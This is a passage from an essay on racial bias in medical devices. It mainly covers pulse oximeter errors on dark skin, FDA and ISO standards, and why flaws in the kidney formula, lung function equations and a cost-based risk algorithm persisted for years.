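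A follow-up study by the same group, *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023), used measured values instead, from patients at 186 American hospitals. The researchers looked for patients whose first arterial test showed a saturation below 94% while the oximeter showed 94% or more. Black patients had 46% higher odds than White patients of having low oxygen missed in this way. Patients whose low oxygen was missed received a Covid drug after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for those whose low oxygen was detected. The patients who were missed also had 2.4 times the odds of returning to the hospital within 30 days, with a wide margin of error (1.4 to 4.2).

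Neither effect depended clearly on the patient's race. Misleading readings seem to do similar harm to anyone, but Black patients get more of them. Patients whose low oxygen the oximeter missed died no more often than the others, and if anything slightly less often. They were probably less ill, since an oximeter is more likely to miss a true saturation of 93% than one of 80%. The study also left out patients whose low oxygen never showed up in a blood test, and they may have fared worst.

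Researchers at Sutter Health, a hospital system in northern California, reported a longer delay. According to MedTech Dive, they estimated the oximeters' error from 43,753 paired measurements and applied it to 8,735 adults who came to emergency departments with Covid. Overestimating oxygen saturation by about one point in Black patients was associated with starting oxygen 4.5 hours later. A delay of several hours is plausible if saturation falls slowly, but like the first Johns Hopkins study, this one appears to infer the delay from an average error.

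### Less oxygen and less follow-up care

In July 2022 Eric Gottlieb and colleagues reported that Black, Hispanic and Asian intensive-care patients in Boston received less oxygen than White patients. At the same blood oxygen saturation, oximeters read higher in these three groups, so these patients would be expected to receive less oxygen if nurses adjust the flow to the reading. According to Harvard Medical School, the study included 2,667 White, 207 Black, 112 Hispanic and 83 Asian patients, all of whom received oxygen through a tube under the nose. The data came from a single hospital, and the researchers had no measurements of skin color.

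All these studies were limited to patients who had had an arterial blood test, and doctors decide who gets one. *Clinician Behavior When Skin-Tone Affects Test Results* (Alsan, Einav and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using 3.5 million visits to Veterans Health Administration emergency departments between 2014 and 2018, where staff put an oximeter on every patient at intake. It compared Black and White patients with the same reading. Since oximeters read too high on dark skin, the Black patients would on average have had less oxygen in their blood and should have received more follow-up care, but they received less, including less supplemental oxygen.

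Stanford's *How a Biased Medical Device Is Widening the Racial Health Gap* attributes the difference in care to the device, but I don't think the comparison supports that. If doctors had relied only on the oximeter, two patients with the same reading would have received the same care. Something else must have reduced the Black patients' care, and the oximeter's error made the shortfall worse by hiding how much care they needed. On this evidence, a perfect oximeter would narrow the gap between Black and White patients but not close it.

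### Sleep apnea

In November 2026, Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham reported that the error may also affect the diagnosis of sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Sleep laboratories often count a breathing disturbance only if oxygen saturation falls by at least 4 percentage points. The researchers used data from two existing American studies and identified disturbances from airflow alone. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), the share of these disturbances that also met the 4-point rule was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one study and 20% lower in the other. When the researchers scored severity by changes in heart rate, they found no comparable difference.

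This happens because the error on dark skin grows as saturation drops. A constant error would not cause it, because the oximeter would still show every fall in full. But if someone's saturation falls from 96% to 91%, an oximeter that is correct at 96% and 1.5 points too high at 91% shows a fall of only 3.5 points, and the disturbance does not count.

The undercount also matters for insurance. Subramanian, Miner and colleagues (2025), in *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis*, note that Medicare and many other payers accept only the 4-point rule, while the American Academy of Sleep Medicine also allows a rule that counts a 3-point fall or a brief arousal visible in the brain waves. They compared the two rules and found that the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis but race did not. Both studies could be right, because losing a fifth of the counted disturbances changes the diagnosis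 only for patients near a cut-off.

### Studies that measured skin color

The FDA paid for two studies meant to overcome the weaknesses of hospital records, one of children at Stanford and one of adults in San Francisco. In the adult study, EquiOx, staff took oximeter readings and arterial blood samples at the same time from 631 intensive-care patients and measured their skin color with an instrument. The patients' race only loosely matched their pigmentation.

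The bias was milder than the earlier studies suggested. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), the median reading was 1.7 points too low overall and too low in every skin-color group. After adjustment, readings on dark skin were only half a point higher than those on light skin. Because most readings were too low, the higher readings on dark skin were often more accurate.

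But 20% of EquiOx's readings were too high, and this was more common in patients with dark skin. Carolyn Hendrickson, who led the study, told the American College of Cardiology (2025) that this was the "worrisome direction" because it can hide dangerously low oxygen. In *Prospective Clinical Study of Pulse Oximeter Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, Hendrickson, Bickler and colleagues had set out to study critically ill patients with low oxygen, but the data were limited where such errors matter most. Hendrickson called for more observations at low saturations and more patients with dark skin. Across all skin colors, the overall error (Arms) was 3.9 points, above the 3-point limit oximeters have to meet in healthy volunteers.

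The British study *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026) is the best evidence on missed cases. Researchers tested five models of fingertip oximeter that England's National Health Service had lent to Covid patients at home. They took 11,018 paired measurements from 903 intensive-care patients in 24 units, choosing patients so that people with dark skin were well represented. At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, depending on the model.

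These small differences had large effects. The scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less. Among dark-skinned patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeter showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases, depending on the model. For light-skinned patients, the range was 1.2% to 26.9%. When the same model was used on both groups, the rate for dark-skinned patients was 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate for light-skinned patients. False alarms were less common on dark skin.

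The choice of model mattered as much as skin color. A dark-skinned patient using the best of the five models was less likely to be falsely reassured than a light-skinned patient using the worst. This was partly because the better models generally read too low, which means more false alarms for everybody. All five were cheap home devices, so the figures may not apply to hospital monitors.

Manufacturers have reported smaller differences or none. Masimo's laboratory study (Barker and Wilson) found almost no average error in either Black or White volunteers. Its sample was well balanced, with 7,183 pairs of measurements from 39 Black and 36 White volunteers. INSPIRE, a Masimo trial in intensive care, measures skin tone objectively. In October 2025, Medical Economics described its early results as showing parity between pigmentation groups. If the full results agree, they will be much better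 evidence than tests on healthy volunteers, though an independent group should repeat the trial.

### Why the results differ

The average errors in these studies are more similar than their conclusions suggest. The difference between Black and White patients was 1.2 and 0.9 points in the two Johns Hopkins-led studies. The difference between dark and light skin was 0.5 points in EquiOx, and the British study found 0.6 to 1.5. The alarming figures are all counts of missed cases, which a shift of one point can multiply. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same oximeter depending on whether they report the average error or the missed cases.

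Hospital records probably exaggerate the pulse oximeter's error somewhat. If doctors order arterial tests for Black patients only when they look sicker, the Black patients who get tested will have lower true saturations at the same oximeter reading. Alsan's group raised this concern about the earlier research, and their finding that Black patients receive less follow-up care makes it more plausible.

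Records can also mislead because researchers often start from the oximeter reading and ask how many patients had low oxygen, as Sjoding did. The answer depends on how common low oxygen is in the group studied. Suppose an oximeter gives a reassuring reading to 10% of patients with low oxygen and 60% of the others, whatever their skin color. If 5% of a group have low oxygen, 0.9% of the reassuring readings are wrong. If 10% have it, 1.8% are wrong, even though the device is the same. The British researchers avoided this problem by starting from the true saturation, and still found large differences by skin tone. But doctors see only the reading, so the share of reassuring readings that are wrong is more useful to them.

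Laboratory tests, by contrast, understate oximeters' errors in patients, because healthy volunteers are easier to measure. Hendrickson said oximeters had "a lot more uncertainty" in critically ill patients than in the volunteers used to validate them.

Several reassuring hospital studies had too few dark-skinned patients. The largest in the review by Martin and colleagues enrolled 400 people in Australia and New Zealand, only one of whom had dark skin. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, a study of one hospital's records, found no clinically significant difference by skin color, but 90% of its measurements came from patients in the lighter part of the scale. The study also covered only one advanced type of oximeter, so its result may be correct for that device.

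### The FDA's draft

The FDA moved slowly and in public. In November 2022 its outside advisers agreed that prescription oximeters performed differently on dark and light skin and that this put patients at risk. They asked for a standard way of assessing skin color and a lower Arms limit. The agency published a discussion paper a year later, and the advisers broadly supported its plan at a second meeting in February 2024. The FDA issued its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), on January 7, 2025, almost four years after the safety warning.

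| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Paired measurements | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| Dark-skinned volunteers | Two, or 15% if that is more | At least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
| How to assess skin color | Not specified | By eye with a color scale, and with an instrument |
| Arms limit | 3 points, or 3.5 for some sensors | Below 3 points for all sensors |
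| Limit on differences by skin color | None | 1.5 points at saturations above 85%; 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

The color scale is the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten shades. Staff compare it with the volunteer's forehead and assign the person to shades 1–4, 5–7 or 8–10. The instrument gives the individual typology angle, or ITA:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) ÷ b) × 180 ÷ π

L is the skin's lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, and b is how yellow it is. Skin with L = 65 and b = 15 has an ITA of 45°, which counts as light. With L = 30 and the same b, the ITA is −53°, which counts as dark. At least half of the volunteers in the darkest group should have an ITA of −50° or lower, so a company could no longer fill that group with people with medium-brown skin.

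The company must then show three things with statistical confidence: overall Arms is below 3 points, the average error does not differ too much between any two of the three color groups, and the average error does not change too much over a 100-degree range of ITA, measured where the sensor's light enters the skin. The table gives the limits for the last two. Because of the confidence requirement, a measured difference of 1.4 points would usually fail unless the data were very precise.

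This corrects the worst weakness of the old test. The hypothetical oximeter described earlier, which passed with an Arms of 2.6 despite reading 3.5 points too high on dark skin, would fail the new one. The draft also asks companies to print the average error for each skin color group on the labels of prescription oximeters, so hospitals could compare models. It adds a row for performance across skin colors to the table comparing a new device with its predicate.

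The British researchers consider the 1.5-point limit too loose, because differences of that size caused many of the missed cases in their study. A rough calculation supports them. With a large enough study, an oximeter could pass even if its readings had a scatter of 2 points on everyone and were accurate on average on light skin but 1.4 points too high on dark skin. For a patient with a true saturation of 88%, that device would show 92% or more about 2% of the time on light skin and 10% of the time on dark skin.

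The draft also keeps some of the old gaps. Testing still uses healthy volunteers, and companies can still use bench tests to support claims about performance under poor circulation and reuse old clinical data for new monitors. The guidance still doesn't cover oximeters sold for wellness or sport, and its provisions remain recommendations.

A stricter test is also more expensive. Each of the 150 volunteers needs an arterial line and hours of supervision, and a company with several dissimilar sensors may have to repeat the study. Small manufacturers might raise prices or leave the market. Clinics that can't afford the new models could then end up with no oximeters or buy unregulated ones, which could hurt the patients the rules are meant to protect. I would still accept some increase in price, since a hospital oximeter serves thousands of patients, but the case against higher prices is stronger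 for poor countries that rely on American clearances when deciding what to buy.

Cost does not explain the delay in the final guidance, and the comment period on the draft lasted only 60 days. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the FDA had made the final oximeter guidance a second-tier priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, which means the agency plans to publish it if resources permit. Until then, the 2013 guidance still applies, and a company can test a new oximeter with only two dark-skinned people among the subjects.

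### A new international standard

The international standard changed first, in April 2026, when the International Organization for Standardization published a new edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026). It requires more test participants than the 2017 edition and a more even spread of skin pigmentation among them. It also lowers the highest permitted Arms and requires manufacturers to determine how much the average error differs between pigmentation groups and to disclose more about their tests.

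Any company that claims to meet the standard must satisfy these requirements, whereas the FDA only makes recommendations. But the standard is voluntary unless a regulator enforces it. British regulators, for example, expect oximeters to comply but don't require it. The standard's introduction also limits the requirements to what is "achievable within the limits of existing technology", so it is unlikely to force manufacturers to adopt a new kind of sensor.

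A British review of bias in medical devices, led by the public-health professor Margaret Whitehead and published in March 2024, had also examined the problem. It recommended stricter standards for new oximeters and immediate measures to make existing ones safer to use.

### Technical fixes

Manufacturers can calibrate oximeters on a balanced group of volunteers, as Masimo says it does, without new hardware. But this cannot remove the error for each individual, because the oximeter still uses a single calibration curve for both very light and very dark skin.

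Replacing LEDs with lasers deals with the cause more directly, and a prototype gave good results in 18 healthy volunteers. Benner and colleagues also expect single-wavelength light to reduce occult hypoxemia. They used published hospital figures for Black and White patients to estimate what the errors would be with no melanin, but did not test a device. The laser prototype still has to work on cold fingers and at a price hospitals will pay.

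Another approach is to keep the LEDs and correct the calculation for the patient's skin tone. Chan and colleagues developed models that do this and tested them in computer simulations of light passing through skin. A real device would need to measure pigment at the sensor, because asking a nurse to enter the patient's skin color would introduce the same guesswork as the kidney formula. Stanford reports that other researchers are testing sensors that measure reflected green light. None of these approaches has yet been tested on large numbers of sick patients with dark skin.

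Hospitals could also change their cut-offs for giving oxygen. Treating Black patients at a higher reading would catch more cases of low oxygen that are now missed, but it would in effect be a race multiplier for oximeters. It would also be inaccurate, because race is a poor guide to pigmentation and the error differs between oximeter models. Azarbarzin rejects separate thresholds for sleep apnea and wants accurate measurements instead. A higher cut-off for everyone would avoid classifying patients but would cause more false alarms and unnecessary oxygen treatment.

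### Oximeters already in use

The draft guidance covers devices that the FDA has already cleared. It recommends that their manufacturers collect data on performance across skin colors, either in a laboratory or from ordinary hospital use, and submit the results. If a manufacturer has changed only the label, the FDA intends to complete its review within 30 days. An oximeter that passes can carry a statement that it performs comparably on a wide variety of skin tones, and the FDA plans to list such devices on its website.

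This would help hospitals choose new equipment and give them a reason to ask about models missing from the list. But a company that expects its oximeter to fail has little reason to test it. The draft sets no deadline for older devices and doesn't require companies to withdraw those that fail. The FDA can request a recall or take other enforcement action in individual cases, such as when a label is misleading.

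Lawsuits are another way to change what is already on sale. In November 2023 Roots Community Health Center, a clinic in Oakland, California, sued oximeter manufacturers and pharmacy chains. It asked for an end to sales in the state or for warnings about the devices' accuracy on dark skin. A warning is quick and inexpensive to add, but as with the FDA's 2021 notice, a patient who reads it still can't know whether a particular reading of 93% is right.

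For now, doctors and patients mostly have to interpret the readings with care. The British researchers advise giving more weight to trends than to single readings, particularly for patients with darker skin, and the draft FDA label includes similar advice. This advice is sensible because following one patient on one device removes any constant error. But trends on dark skin can still understate a decline, as they did in the sleep apnea studies.

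## Why correction took decades

American laboratories used a race multiplier for 22 years before the main kidney organizations recommended dropping it. Jubran and Tobin warned about oximeters in 1990, and 36 years later the FDA has not finished its stricter test. People have blamed ignorance, cost, racism and honest disagreement for these delays. Each cause implies a different answer to who failed to act and what changed their minds. Three other medical tools and an earlier change to the kidney formula help tell the causes apart.

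### Who knew about the flaws

Ignorance explains only part of the delay in correcting pulse oximeters. Some doctors did not know about the flaw. Sjoding had not heard of it in his training, and hospitals began comparing patients by race only after 2020. But the organizations that could have fixed the devices knew much earlier. Nonin tried to reduce the error in the 2000s, and the FDA asked for dark-skinned volunteers in 2013. Hospitals still use the same oximeters, even though the flaw has been public knowledge since 2021.

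Ignorance explains even less of the delay in correcting the kidney formula. In *Materialized Oppression in Medical Tools and Technologies*, the philosophers Liao and Carbonell distinguish overt biases from covert ones, which only an audit can reveal. They count eGFR's bias as overt because laboratories printed the racial labels on the report. Some doctors did not realize that their software had chosen a result for them, but laboratory directors and guideline writers knew about the multiplier. Nobody knew before 2020 how many patients it affected, but researchers could have worked that out years earlier from existing records.

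### Small errors and accepted risks

Manufacturers and regulators may have known about the oximeter error and thought it too small to matter. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, a review that pools earlier studies, puts the average overestimate in Black patients at 1.52 points, although it rates this evidence as low-certainty. It also puts Arms at around 2 points or lower, well within the FDA's limit of 3. An oximeter with this average error would pass even with a scatter of 2.5 points, because its Arms would be √(1.52² + 2.5²), or about 2.9, so a company could sincerely believe that it had no defect.

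This fits the oximeter history well, since pressure for a new standard grew once researchers counted missed cases instead of average errors. It does not fit the kidney formula, because nobody thought that raising a result by 16% or 21% was trivial. The multiplier's defenders kept it because they thought the difference was large enough to need correcting.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a fuller account of how experts come to accept a known fault. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because rubber seals called O-rings let hot gas escape from a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. A presidential commission concluded that managers under schedule pressure had broken NASA's rules and taken a chance. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) writes that she first believed this, then found in the archives that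 the managers' supposed violations were actions that followed the rules.

NASA had a written procedure for deciding which remaining risks were acceptable before a launch. When a shuttle came back with O-ring damage, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analyzed it and judged it acceptable. If the next flight went well, that judgment became a precedent, and they accepted more damage over the years. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Tight budgets and schedules made such compromises seem ordinary to engineers as well as managers. The review process also hid how serious the problem was, because day-long arguments at the lowest level were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

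Oximeter clearance worked in a similar way. Each cleared device could serve as a precedent for the next, and the regulator saw a single pooled accuracy figure, when a breakdown by skin color might have caused alarm. Vaughan also describes "mixed" signals, in which one flight had damage and the next several had none. Hospital studies of oximeters were similarly mixed, since reassuring results followed Jubran and Tobin's warning.

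But NASA's engineers could inspect the O-rings after every flight, whereas a doctor cannot see that a steady reading is three points too high. Most doctors never had a warning to get used to, so Vaughan's theory fits manufacturers and regulators better than hospitals. It fits the kidney formula poorly, because the race term was approved practice from the beginning and nobody had to learn to tolerate it. The closest parallel is that American specialists treated the bad results from Africa as a local problem. AHRQ PSNet's *Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary by a federal health agency, describes a similar habit at NASA of explaining away unwelcome test results.

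The commission's harsher view is still the main alternative to Vaughan's. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan replies that the engineers who opposed the last launch had themselves accepted the O-ring risk earlier. For oximeters, though, the harsher view has some support. If Kryger remembers correctly that companies refused to share their calibration data, the refusal was a choice, not just a side effect of how the companies were organized.

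Vaughan's theory is also easier to apply afterward than in advance, because almost any flaw that lasts long enough can be called normalized. Knowing about the pattern may not prevent it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book, and that the investigation's findings resembled those on Challenger.

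### Whether a replacement existed

The lack of a replacement is a weak excuse for the delay in correcting the kidney formula, although hospitals do need something to replace a flawed tool with. CKD-EPI built the 2021 formula from the same data as the 2009 one, so it could have published a version without race in 2009. It did not try, presumably because it thought the race term belonged in the formula.

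The best comparison for oximeters is the handheld meter that hospitals have used since 1980 to estimate bilirubin in newborns by shining light into the skin. Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that causes jaundice and can damage a baby's brain at high levels. It absorbs blue light most strongly at about 450 nanometers, where melanin also absorbs a lot, so dark skin can disturb the measurement.

An early meter, the JM-102, had this problem. Researchers were testing its successor, the JM-103, by 2005. It compares light that has taken a short path through the skin with light that has taken a longer one. Both paths cross the thin outer layer that contains melanin, so the difference between them should depend mainly on the deeper tissue, where the bilirubin is. A competing device, the BiliChek, splits the reflected light into 221 narrow bands, according to *Transcutaneous bilirubin nomograms in African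 neonates*, and subtracts the part due to melanin.

Raimondi, Lama and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring transcutaneous bilirubin*, compared two bilirubin meters with blood tests in 289 newborns in Naples and judged them reliable whatever the baby's skin color. But only 36 of the babies were African, and the main evidence was a correlation, which cannot reveal a constant error. Ferrari, Quaresima and Scholkmann, in a 2022 reply to Tobin and Jubran, cited bilirubin meters as proof that a device can correct for melanin. They called for cheap oximeters that use more wavelengths to make the same correction, and noted that expensive oximeters with extra wavelengths were already sold for other purposes.

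The correction in bilirubin meters was incomplete. In *Skin color influences transcutaneous bilirubin measurements*, Dam-Vervloet, Morsink and colleagues (2024) tested a later model, the JM-105, on artificial skin. At a bilirubin level of 250 micromoles per liter, it read 26 to 132 too low through the pigmented layers, and the error was larger with more pigment. The manufacturer stated an accuracy of 25.5, and doctors commonly allow a safety margin of 50. Skin as dark as the darkest layers is probably rare in newborns, and studies of real babies disagree even about the direction of the error. Still, a manufacturer's claim to have corrected for melanin evidently needs checking.

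Makers of bilirubin meters tried to correct for melanin when most oximeter makers did not, probably because they found it harder to ignore. A bilirubin meter doesn't use the pulse, so its designers had no theory that the effect of pigment would cancel out. Hospitals also often follow a worrying reading with a blood test from the baby's heel, which can show that a meter is inaccurate.

The oximeter industry could have tried a correction decades ago, but it had no proven design to copy. Manufacturers could always have calibrated on a balanced group of volunteers, as Masimo says it did.

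### Responsibility and cost

The history of the kidney formula looks like what one would expect if nobody was responsible for the fix, with a long delay and then quick progress once someone took charge. Researchers published the formula, guideline groups recommended it, laboratories programmed it, and the transplant network let hospitals choose which formula to use. Liao and Carbonell call such cases a "moral aggregation problem", the philosopher Katrina Hutchison's term for many separate actions that seem harmless but add up to a serious harm. After two national organizations endorsed a replacement, about 30% of surveyed laboratories adopted it within six months.

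Oximeters did have responsible organizations. Each company controlled its own calibration, and the FDA could refuse clearance. But a company could say that it followed the guidance, and the FDA could say that it had asked for dark-skinned volunteers. The delay has continued even though the FDA has clearly been responsible for fixing the standard since 2022, so giving one organization clear responsibility is not enough to prevent delay.

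Cost is a natural explanation for that continuing delay, because companies have to run larger studies and perhaps redesign sensors, and hospitals have to buy new devices. It is a much less convincing explanation for why the kidney formula lasted so long, because laboratories had already changed it once. In the mid-2000s, manufacturers recalibrated their creatinine tests to a common reference method, and the formula's developers lowered its first constant from 186 to 175 to match but left the race multiplier at about 1.21.

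The new constant was about 6% lower, while dropping the race multiplier would have lowered Black patients' results by about 17%. The profession put all this effort into the smaller change. It had a good reason to treat the two differently, since everyone agreed that the old constant was wrong and most specialists thought the race multiplier was correct. Even so, many laboratories were still using the old constant in 2011. The difficulty of switching can delay a change that nobody opposes, but it doesn't explain why nobody proposed dropping the race multiplier.

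The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean was even easier to correct. It estimates the chance that a woman who has had a caesarean can give birth vaginally next time. The original version, from 2007, gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance than other women with the same history, which could steer them toward another caesarean. It was an online calculator from a single research network, so correcting it required no new machines and no agreement among thousands of laboratories.

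The calculator nevertheless included race until 2021. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (Floyd, Pillai and Artiga, 2026) reports that the change raised the estimated chance for Black and Hispanic patients from 35–65% to above 65%. If cost or divided responsibility had been the main barrier, this tool should have changed long before the kidney formula, but both changed in the same year.

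Cost matters more once people have decided to act. It helps explain why, as McGovern reports, health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney formula unevenly.

### The influence of the people harmed

The dates of other changes suggest that political pressure mattered a great deal. A calculator for urinary infections in children also dropped race in 2021, according to Floyd and colleagues. Guidelines on newborn jaundice followed in 2022, and lung function equations and a major heart-risk calculator in 2023. These tools had different owners and relied on different evidence, and some of the practices were decades old. It would be a strange coincidence if the scientific case against all of them had matured within three years of the 2020 protests. But not every tool changed, and in 2025 researchers still counted 42 risk calculators that used race.

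Most of this pressure came from students and doctors rather than the patients who had been harmed, which suggests that the patients had little influence. Kidney patients could hardly complain about a multiplier that nobody had mentioned to them, and patients with falsely normal oximeter readings would not know that anything was wrong.

Liao and Carbonell explain how a group's lack of power can affect a device even if nobody wishes the group harm. They call a device oppressive when its errors result from past unequal treatment, contribute to more of it, and harm a group that society already disadvantages. An electric chainsaw that is more dangerous for left-handed people is biased but not oppressive, because left-handed people are not an oppressed group.

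In their view, oximeters read too high on dark skin through an accident of physics, and the error could have gone the other way. But they don't see it as an accident that companies tested mostly light-skinned people, or that the industry neglected the studies that found a problem. They also point to invisibility, since few people notice the error, and expediency, since each doctor, company or hospital saves effort by leaving the device as it is.

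Their account fits the choice of calibration volunteers very well. Manufacturers would surely have noticed sooner if their devices had failed on most of their test subjects. But the account doesn't easily explain bilirubin meters, which manufacturers at least tried to correct for dark skin, even though dark-skinned newborns had no more influence than dark-skinned adults. The visibility of the error seems to have mattered regardless of how much power the patients had.

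The kidney formula also shows why Liao and Carbonell's claim is hard to test. The multiplier kept some Black patients off the transplant list, but it let others keep a useful drug or donate a kidney. Liao and Carbonell accept that both too much and too little treatment can be signs of oppression. This may be true, but an error in either direction would then confirm their claim. They also rely on the story that Hewlett-Packard's ear oximeter was calibrated with each patient's blood, which Hewlett-Packard's own engineers contradicted in 1976.

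Tobin and Jubran object to calling oximeters biased. Although "bias" is a standard statistical term, they think it suggests that "inanimate objects are capable of racial prejudice", and they would rather report the mean and standard deviation. Their objection is mostly about wording, since they also write that medical knowledge produced in and for White people leads to worse results for patients of color.

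Liao and Carbonell use "biased" in a minimal sense that applies even to a coin that lands on heads too often, so they are not claiming that devices have attitudes. Tobin and Jubran's terms have the practical advantage of directing attention to calibration, where an engineer can fix the error, rather than to a search for a prejudiced designer. But a mean and a standard deviation help only if someone calculates them separately for dark-skinned patients, and the reasons nobody did were partly social.

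### Sincere disagreement and the spirometer

Experts may also have left the flaws alone because they honestly disagreed about whether they were flaws. Lung function tests are a useful comparison because their race adjustment lasted much longer and specialists still argue about it. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out. Its software compares the result with a prediction for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and for decades the prediction also depended on race. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* gives the older race adjustment factors as 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients.

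A man whose predicted value is 4 liters and who blows out 3 has a result of 75%, below the traditional cut-off of 80%. If his chart records him as Black, the prediction drops to 3.52 liters, his result rises to 85%, and the test counts as normal.

The historian Lundy Braun traced this practice back to slavery in *Breathing Race into the Machine* (2014). *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* summarizes how Samuel Cartwright, a nineteenth-century plantation physician, used a spirometer on enslaved Black people and free White people. He found lung function about 20% lower in the Black group and took this as evidence that Black people were suited to slavery. Later researchers also found differences and often assumed they were innate.

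In 1974 a study of asbestos workers led to the first general correction factor, 13.2% for Black patients. Manufacturers then built such factors into their spirometers. Liao and Carbonell recount that Braun visited clinics where the staff did not know which standard their spirometers used. In 2012 an international group replaced the fixed factors with separate equations for each racial group, but these still predicted lower values for Black patients. The American Thoracic Society did not recommend equations without race until April 2023.

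Braun's history shows how users can come to trust an old assumption once it is built into a machine, because they suppose that someone must have checked it. Something similar happened with the kidney formula, whose muscle-mass explanation rested on three small studies that few doctors had read. Financial interests could also help such an assumption survive. British researchers assessing coal miners' compensation claims once suggested that a "Welsh racial factor" might explain the miners' poor lung function. They later dropped the idea, but it would have helped anyone who wanted to avoid blaming coal dust.

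A kidney formula estimates something that researchers can measure, so a study in Kinshasa could show that the race multiplier was wrong there. A spirometer, by contrast, measures the lungs directly, and the race adjustment changes only what counts as normal. If Black Americans have smaller lung volumes partly because of polluted air and dangerous jobs, a separate norm makes the damage look normal, and no measurement of lung volume can reveal the mistake.

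Researchers had no direct way to check the race adjustment for lung function, so they had to look at what happened to patients. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that low lung function carries a similar risk of death whatever the patient's race, and that adjusting for race does not improve predictions of clinical events. The lack of a direct check probably helped the lung adjustment outlast the kidney multiplier.

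Braun's critics can accept this history and still object to the conclusion that some draw from it. Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, does not dispute the racist past of lung function equations, but asks whether medicine is ready to ignore differences related to ancestry. *Is lung function in a race against time?* (Cooper and Stanojevic, 2024), the article he answers, agrees that measured differences exist and attributes them to many exposures over a lifetime. Wallbanks is right that a number's origin does not settle whether it is useful today. The evidence on death and illness is a better argument against the adjustment than Cartwright's role in its history.

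As with kidney equations, removing race from lung equations would help some Black people and harm others. Floyd and colleagues cite a study in which equations without race would raise disability payments to Black veterans with lung disease by 17% but double the number of Black adults disqualified from firefighting jobs.

The kidney formula lasted so long largely because experts sincerely disagreed about it. Its developers defended it openly, with American data that partly supported them. But disagreement seems not to have been the only barrier, because hospitals began dropping the multiplier before the new evidence that should have settled the dispute arrived. The formula stayed in use while experts argued, which left the burden of proof on its critics.

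Because the hospital studies of oximeters conflicted, there was reasonable doubt about the error until the San Francisco tests of 2005 and 2007. After those tests, the dispute was mainly about how much the error mattered to patients.

### The barriers compared

The kidney formula probably went uncorrected for so long mainly because people believed in the race term and the patients lacked influence. For oximeters, the main barriers before 2020 were that the error was invisible and the standard was lenient. Since then, the cost of new tests and devices has mattered more.

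| Barrier | Kidney multiplier | Oximeter error | What removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not widely known | Weak; the labels were on the report | Strong for doctors, weak for makers and the FDA | Sjoding's study and press coverage, 2020–2021 |
| Small or within specification | Weak | Strong | Counts of missed cases; a stricter international standard in 2026, with the FDA's still a draft |
| No better replacement | Weak; the data existed by 2009 | Partial; better calibration was possible, a full fix unproven | The 2021 formula; for oximeters, not yet removed |
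| Nobody responsible | Strong | Partial; companies and the FDA shared the task | The kidney task force, 2020–2021; the FDA's review from 2022 |
| Costly to switch | Weak before 2021, moderate after | Strong, especially since 2020 | Software updates for kidneys; for oximeters, not yet removed |
| Little influence | Strong | Strong | Protests and petitions in 2020, pressure from senators in 2021; only partly removed |
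| Sincere disagreement | Strong | Moderate until 2005, weaker after | For kidneys, a decision despite continuing dispute; for oximeters, laboratory tests |

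## Known defects in clinical AI

American hospitals use predictive software to decide who gets extra care and whom to check for dangerous infections, and some doctors ask chatbots medical questions. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers reported serious defects in all three kinds of tool. The best-documented correction is to a model that detects sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations still ran the old version, even though software should be easier to correct than an oximeter because nobody has to replace a device.

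### A risk score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

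At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year, and hospitals treated that cost as a measure of need. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination keep some Black patients from getting care even when they have insurance. Software that predicts cost correctly will therefore rank these patients as healthier than they are.

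The score predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The industry also judged such software by how well it predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries did when it evaluated the ten most widely used products. Like the pooled accuracy figure for oximeters, this test could not reveal the problem.

The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in the label, the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

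| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
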